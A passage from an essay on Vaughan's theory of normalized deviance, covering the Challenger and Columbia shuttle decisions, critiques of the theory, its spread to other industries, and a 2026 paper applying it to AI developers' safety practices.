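where the data determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They fitted one version to the number of damaged rings on each flight and another to whether a flight had any damage at all, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. Their estimate of the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the forecast they used for the launch. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

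The 13 percent figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, but the direction of the effect is much better established. Even 2 percent is alarming for a crewed vehicle. Allinson reports that NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, which is 2,000 times lower.

It is less certain that the full chart would have stopped the launch. The chart shows that cold made damage more likely, but Thiokol's managers already accepted damage and were relying on the primary ring's margin and the secondary ring. The engineers needed evidence that cold could make both rings fail to counter that argument. Their 1985 laboratory tests of how slowly cold rings recovered their shape were more relevant than the flight record.

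The missing chart is also hard to reconcile with Vaughan's verdict that the group followed all the demands of its culture. She writes that a chart of every launch would have met the technical culture's demand for rigor, so by that standard the participants did not fully conform. They insisted on quantitative evidence but examined only part of it, which looks more like poor analysis under time pressure than an excess of rigor.

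### Agency, power and blame

When Boisjoly read Vaughan's manuscript, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had argued harder than anyone against the launch, and he felt her explanation denied him the capacity to act.

Allinson makes a similar objection at length. He quotes Vaughan's conclusion that it was "unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise", given the cultures the participants belonged to. He takes this to mean they had no choice and accuses her of treating them as cogs in a machine. He goes too far, since an unlikely choice is still possible. But he also quotes her description of the participants' behavior as "scripted in advance", which makes his reading easier to understand. Vaughan later compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents and wrote that both might have been prevented because their causes were systemic and not random. This counters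 the charge that disaster was inevitable, but it doesn't settle how much any one person could have done that night.

Allan McDonald's conduct is good evidence that individuals had some freedom. He was a Thiokol manager with the same training and the same customer as his colleagues, yet he kept arguing after his company had changed its position. He published a memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, with James Hansen in 2009. An Air University review, also titled *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, presents the book as an attempt to explain how NASA came to overrule his warning. The blog post *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) credits the memoir with a "somewhat different understanding" of the disaster from Vaughan's. McDonald's later career shows that dissent did not have to end a career. According to Michigan Public (2021), Thiokol eventually promoted him to vice president and put him in charge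 of redesigning the joints, which worked when flights resumed in 1988.

A further objection is that explaining the decision by "culture" can obscure the role of power. Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and its managers outranked the engineers whose recommendation they reversed. One engineer told investigators in March 1986 that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Vaughan cites this as an example of conformity to hierarchy, but it is equally about who had the authority to decide. Someone who fully accepts an organization's values can still lose an argument because of rank.

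Vaughan also considers power, but she locates most of it higher up. Top NASA officials, Congress and the White House made the bargains that put the boosters on a tight schedule, and NASA's leaders chose to send civilians on the shuttle to promote the agency. Vaughan had classed Challenger as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complex systems make inevitable. Perrow disagreed, according to Allinson. If the technology did not make the accident unavoidable, the decisions of powerful people matter more. Perrow also discussed Challenger in the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*.

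Allinson's best argument concerns the burden of proof. Nobody can prove that a launch will fail, so those who want to risk lives should have to show that it is safe. Vaughan's book explains that the burden shifted because Thiokol had departed from its usual support for flying. This description of how the participants thought agrees with Lund's testimony, but it doesn't justify the shift, because a contractor that changes its mind about safety gives its customer a reason for more caution. Vaughan's own view that concern should have been enough to stop the launch also supports Allinson's argument.

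Allinson is less reliable on the facts of the evening. He writes that the engineers unanimously opposed launching, but Vaughan found that some supported it.

Vaughan's position on punishment is more moderate than her critics suggest. She writes that "people must be held responsible" for actions that cause social harm, but she doubts that the threat of punishment deters people who do not think they are doing anything wrong. If an organization fires a manager and changes nothing else, the successor will face the same pressures. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed evidence of a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

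Vaughan then extends the idea of normalization to people who knew they were breaking the law, such as electrical-equipment executives who fixed prices and regarded it as normal in their industry. This makes the concept harder to test, because evidence that people knew their conduct was illegal no longer shows whether they had normalized it or were amoral calculators.

There is good evidence that the Challenger launch was not a deliberate gamble, but people can also be to blame for what they failed to ask or pass on. Vaughan argues that the reporting rules did not require Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz to mention the engineers' objections when they telephoned Arnold Aldrich that night. Allinson answers that in an emergency people sometimes have to do more than the rules require, and he is right on this point. Officials later testified that they would have stopped the launch. They had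 good reason to think so in hindsight, but Mulloy and Reinartz could have given them the chance by adding a sentence to that call.

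## 1996 to 2026: the Columbia accident and later uses of the theory

Accident investigators traditionally looked for a technical fault and then for individual failings such as poor training, fatigue or negligence. *The Challenger Launch Decision* gave them reason to examine budgets, reporting lines and the history of earlier decisions as well. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that many organizations contacted her about reducing error after the book came out, but NASA did not.

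### Rival theories of accidents

The British sociologist Barry Turner had already argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters incubate for years, as warning signs accumulate and people overlook or misread them because of what they believe about hazards. This explains why so many disasters look foreseeable afterwards. Vaughan adopted the idea of a long incubation, but engineers at NASA had noticed the O-ring damage, measured it, discussed it and formally accepted it. Her theory explains how people can formally review a warning and conclude that it is evidence of safety.

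Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and in which trouble spreads faster than people can stop it. His theory best explains sudden combinations of failures, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and operators could not tell what was happening because their instruments gave contradictory readings. It fits the O-rings less well, because engineers knew which part was malfunctioning and had years to redesign it.

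In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker described how organizations under competitive pressure move toward the limit of safe operation through small adaptations, each of which makes the next easier to justify. His account overlaps heavily with Vaughan's, but it also covers cases in which no damaged part comes back for inspection, such as a company gradually lengthening its maintenance intervals. Vaughan's theory is narrower and easier to check because it requires a record of anomalies that people examined and accepted.

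### The loss of Columbia

Vaughan ended her book by warning that another accident was likely because the conditions behind Challenger were returning at NASA as she wrote. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way to land in Florida, killing its seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identified the physical cause as a piece of insulating foam that came off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas flowed through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

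A prediction with no date or mechanism can easily come true for a vehicle as dangerous as the shuttle. The history of the foam tests the theory better because it shows whether NASA had again accepted a known problem step by step.

The shuttle's specifications did not permit foam to strike the orbiter. But designers expected launch and re-entry to damage the orbiter's fragile heat-resistant tiles, and managers budgeted for replacing them from the start. When foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, engineers treated it as a maintenance problem. NASA came to label later strikes "in-family", meaning that the problem was within past experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) thought that foam might have come off on every flight. On about 10 percent of the flights with visible evidence, it came from the left bipod ramp, a part of the tank's insulation. The piece that hit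 Columbia came from the same ramp.

Managers had formally recorded each earlier loss from the ramp as an in-flight anomaly. In October 2002, on STS-112, a large piece from the ramp damaged part of a booster. It was the first known loss from the ramp in ten years, but managers gave it the lower status of an "action". They scheduled the deadline for corrective action to fall after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. Nobody tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

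As with the O-rings, each foam strike that NASA accepted became a precedent for the next. Events during Columbia's last flight also resembled the Challenger teleconference. Cameras had recorded the foam strike, and worried engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. Managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage would only need repair after landing. They expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which was hard to do without the images. The engineers took their concerns partway up the hierarchy and then fell silent.

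### Where the two accidents differed

Vaughan's *Changing NASA*, a chapter in a NASA history volume, describes several differences between the two accidents. The Challenger teleconference took one evening and involved few people, whereas NASA had 16 days to consider the foam strike and people throughout the agency saw the video. Booster engineers had written a series of worried memos before Challenger, but investigators found no similar series about foam. Vaughan suggests that this was because NASA had classed tile damage as routine before the first launch. If so, "normalization of deviance" fits the foam strikes a little awkwardly, because the people who assessed them had expected damaged tiles all along, even though the strikes violated the written specifications.

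The two accidents differ most in how managers treated rules. The CAIB counted an informal chain of command that operated "outside the organization's rules" among the causes of the Columbia accident. According to Vaughan, managers relied on one influential person's opinion instead of hard data, yet blocked the engineers' requests for images because the requests had not gone through the proper channels. This makes it hard to explain both accidents by conformity. The managers held their subordinates to procedure but did not follow it themselves, which suggests that rank mattered more than a shared respect for rules.

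### Problems that stopped the shuttle

The CAIB's most useful evidence came from other faults in the same period. NASA had stopped launching, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked metal balls in the tie-rod assemblies. Vaughan also cites a cracked fuel duct in the main propulsion system. NASA had the same budget, leaders and schedule when it grounded the shuttle for these faults as when it kept flying with foam damage.

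Schedule pressure and organizational structure therefore cannot explain the foam decisions by themselves. According to the CAIB, the other faults were clearly connected to losing the vehicle, while foam had hit the shuttle repeatedly without serious harm. This supports Vaughan's emphasis on how people interpret evidence, but the theory would be stronger if it could predict which signals an organization will consider clear. A hole in the wing was also clearly connected to losing the vehicle, but NASA lacked a test of whether foam could make one.

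Repairing the fuel-line and tie-rod faults, which NASA recognized as dangerous, also caused delays that left no spare time before a space station launch that management had set for February 2004. Those delays made the agency less willing to stop for a problem that it did not recognize as dangerous.

### How independent was the confirmation?

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, read Vaughan's book within two weeks of the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. Copies soon circulated in the board's offices. When Vaughan arrived in Houston to testify in April 2003, the members investigating NASA's decisions were already convinced that foam was another case of normalized deviance. The board had planned three chapters on the accident's social causes, and their topics matched the three parts of her explanation.

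The investigators asked Vaughan to comment on their drafts. In June she proposed an outline that gave the three social causes equal weight and connected them. Gehman agreed except about history, which he called "a scene setter, not a cause". Vaughan offered to write a chapter as an experiment and joined the board's staff and payroll. On 21 July she sent in a draft of "History as Cause: Columbia and Challenger", which Gehman immediately accepted as chapter 8. The board later spent four hours going through it line by line, and she cut it from 25 pages to 18 because the board objected to its style and length.

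During this time Vaughan continued to give interviews as a university sociologist without telling reporters about her new position. She later described this as deception. This suited the board, because she could publicly support its interpretation while appearing independent.

Vaughan contributed much less to the CAIB's evidence. Its investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted over 200 formal interviews, and the board members did much of the fieldwork themselves. Two weeks before Vaughan testified, Sally Ride, who had also served on the Rogers Commission, said publicly that she heard an "echo" of Challenger. The Air Force staff who drafted the chapter on organizational causes initially preferred psychological explanations, so the board considered an alternative to Vaughan's explanation.

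Vaughan also reported that in April she had found no evidence that schedule pressure directly affected the decisions about Columbia, although it had affected those about Challenger. That summer, an investigator in the field supplied detailed evidence that it had affected the Columbia decisions too. Her willingness to report the initial mismatch makes her comparison more credible, although the board had already been working with her theory for months when the new evidence arrived.

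The CAIB independently established that NASA had flown for years with a known problem and had stopped flights because of other problems. The board's agreement with Vaughan about the reasons is weaker confirmation of her theory, because she helped write the board's explanation and most of the people who judged it had been using her concepts. A stricter test would have been to give the same records to investigators who had not read her book.

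### NASA's response

After Vaughan's testimony, a NASA associate administrator spent two hours on the phone with her denying any similarity between the accidents. He admitted after the report came out that he had been wrong. Warwick reported in the aviation publication FlightGlobal that the CAIB had made 29 recommendations and required NASA to carry out 15 before the shuttle flew again. The board doubted that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

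After Challenger, the Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with authority over every safety organization in the agency. NASA created the office, but the space centers' own safety staff still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore asked for an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

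In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that NASA hurried to build a new safety center after officials heard about the board's recommendation at a press announcement. When the full report appeared, they discovered that the board had meant something else. They kept the center, which reviewed old decisions about recurring anomalies, and started work on a second organization.

Changing the culture was harder, partly because the CAIB had given little guidance on how to do it. At a dinner at NASA headquarters, Vaughan suggested placing sociologists and anthropologists throughout the agency to observe and report on its culture. NASA would replace them every year, before they came to share the assumptions they were studying. The manager of the International Space Station program wanted to try this, and in January 2004 Vaughan wrote a proposal.

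By then headquarters had requested proposals for its own study of the whole agency's culture. It published the request on 16 December 2003, set a deadline of 6 January, and expected data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan pointed out that an order to fix a deadline-driven culture had led to another tight deadline. In February the station manager dropped the plan for resident ethnographers, fearing trouble if the ethnographers' findings contradicted the larger study.

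The winning contractor surveyed staff, but only 40 percent responded. Vaughan objected that a survey relies on insiders, who may not notice their own assumptions. She also thought the contractor had reduced the CAIB's findings to problems of communication and decision-making, leaving out schedule pressure and the distribution of power. She had proposed a rival method, so she was not a neutral judge, but a 40 percent response rate is a weak basis for describing a whole agency.

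The shuttle returned to flight in 2005 and flew 22 more missions without losing another crew before NASA retired it in 2011. This record is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the shuttle had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely even without them.

### From following rules to breaking them

During the Columbia investigation, journalists began to use Vaughan's terms whether or not they quoted her. "Normalization of deviance" was short enough for a news story, but the stories usually left out the connection between a budget decision in Congress and an engineer's risk assessment. The phrase's meaning also changed as it spread to other industries. People now often use it for rule-breaking that colleagues tolerate because nothing bad has happened yet.

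*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) defines the term roughly as people becoming less sensitive to risk as they repeatedly depart from standard procedures without bad consequences. In its examples, clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before an operation ends so they can prepare the room sooner, and firefighters skip safety checks before entering a damaged building.

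At NASA, the joint did not perform as its designers had predicted, and the engineers mostly followed the rules in responding to this. The remedy therefore differs from the one for a hospital where staff ignore the rule about monitors. The hospital can enforce the rule or change the schedule that makes staff ignore it. Stricter enforcement at NASA in 1985 would have sent a missing report to Level II, but it would also have produced more decisions to fly that were correctly signed.

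Vaughan herself helped broaden the term's meaning. She had already applied normalization to executives who knowingly fixed prices. In *System Effects* she added the fraud at the energy company Enron, drug use in professional sport and American soldiers' abuse of prisoners in Iraq. Like Challenger, these cases may have involved a gradual slide, but many of the people involved knew they were breaking rules.

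### The review of 33 studies

Sedlar and colleagues searched four academic databases in February 2021 for papers on normalized deviance or normalized risk. They found 147 and kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries, including health care, oil and gas, rail and aviation. They left out papers that discussed only the space shuttle. One researcher then coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven components:

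- people becoming used to risk
- production pressure
- the design of procedures and workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- the response to early warnings

All seven appeared across the main industries, but not equally often. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health care papers. Only three of those papers discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries. The reviewers suggest that medicine's emphasis on individual blame may make people less open about risky habits.

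The Sedlar review is a good guide to how researchers use the idea but much weaker evidence that the idea is true. Most of the papers it covered offered concepts or reinterpreted existing cases and accident reports, and 21 of the 33 relied on secondary data. The reviewers did not formally assess the papers' quality and describe their own model of how the components interact as untested. They searched for papers that used the term, so it is unsurprising that they found its familiar components in every industry.

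They also cite a more quantitative study by Dillon and colleagues (2013), which found that reports of shuttle anomalies declined over time before both accidents. Dillon's team thought this was probably because people had stopped reporting familiar problems, not because engineers had solved them. Both could have happened, but Vaughan's theory would predict the decline.

Research that begins with accidents cannot show how often organizations accept anomalies without coming to harm, or how others avoid accepting them. Vaughan's contrasting case was air traffic control, which she was already studying when Columbia was lost and later covered in her book *Dead Reckoning* (2021). Controllers keep aircraft a specified distance apart and learn to notice and correct small deviations before they grow. Shuttle engineers had to work out which deviations were dangerous while the shuttle was already in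 service. The contrast suggests that clear standards and rapid feedback make normalization less likely, although the two jobs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

### AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to companies building the most advanced AI systems. It identifies four mechanisms, which only partly match Vaughan's three causes.

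| Barkett and colleagues | Closest part of Vaughan's explanation |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | Culture of production, without its professional norms |
| False assurance from prior success | Production of culture, with less attention to technical analysis |
| Structural secrecy | Structural secrecy |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Part of structural secrecy |

Barkett and colleagues treat oversight separately because of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the US aviation regulator. AI companies similarly write and enforce many of their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues also cite safety researchers who resigned and said their employers were putting products first.

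They acknowledge that this is also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from normalization of deviance, they propose coding successive revisions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information. If companies are normalizing deviance, the wording should become more permissive and changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release.

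The test is practical because the policies are public, but it could miss the process Vaughan described, in which NASA's engineers accepted more and more damage while the launch rules stayed largely the same. Equivalent evidence at an AI company would be internal records of unexpected model behavior and of the reasons people gave for releasing the model anyway.
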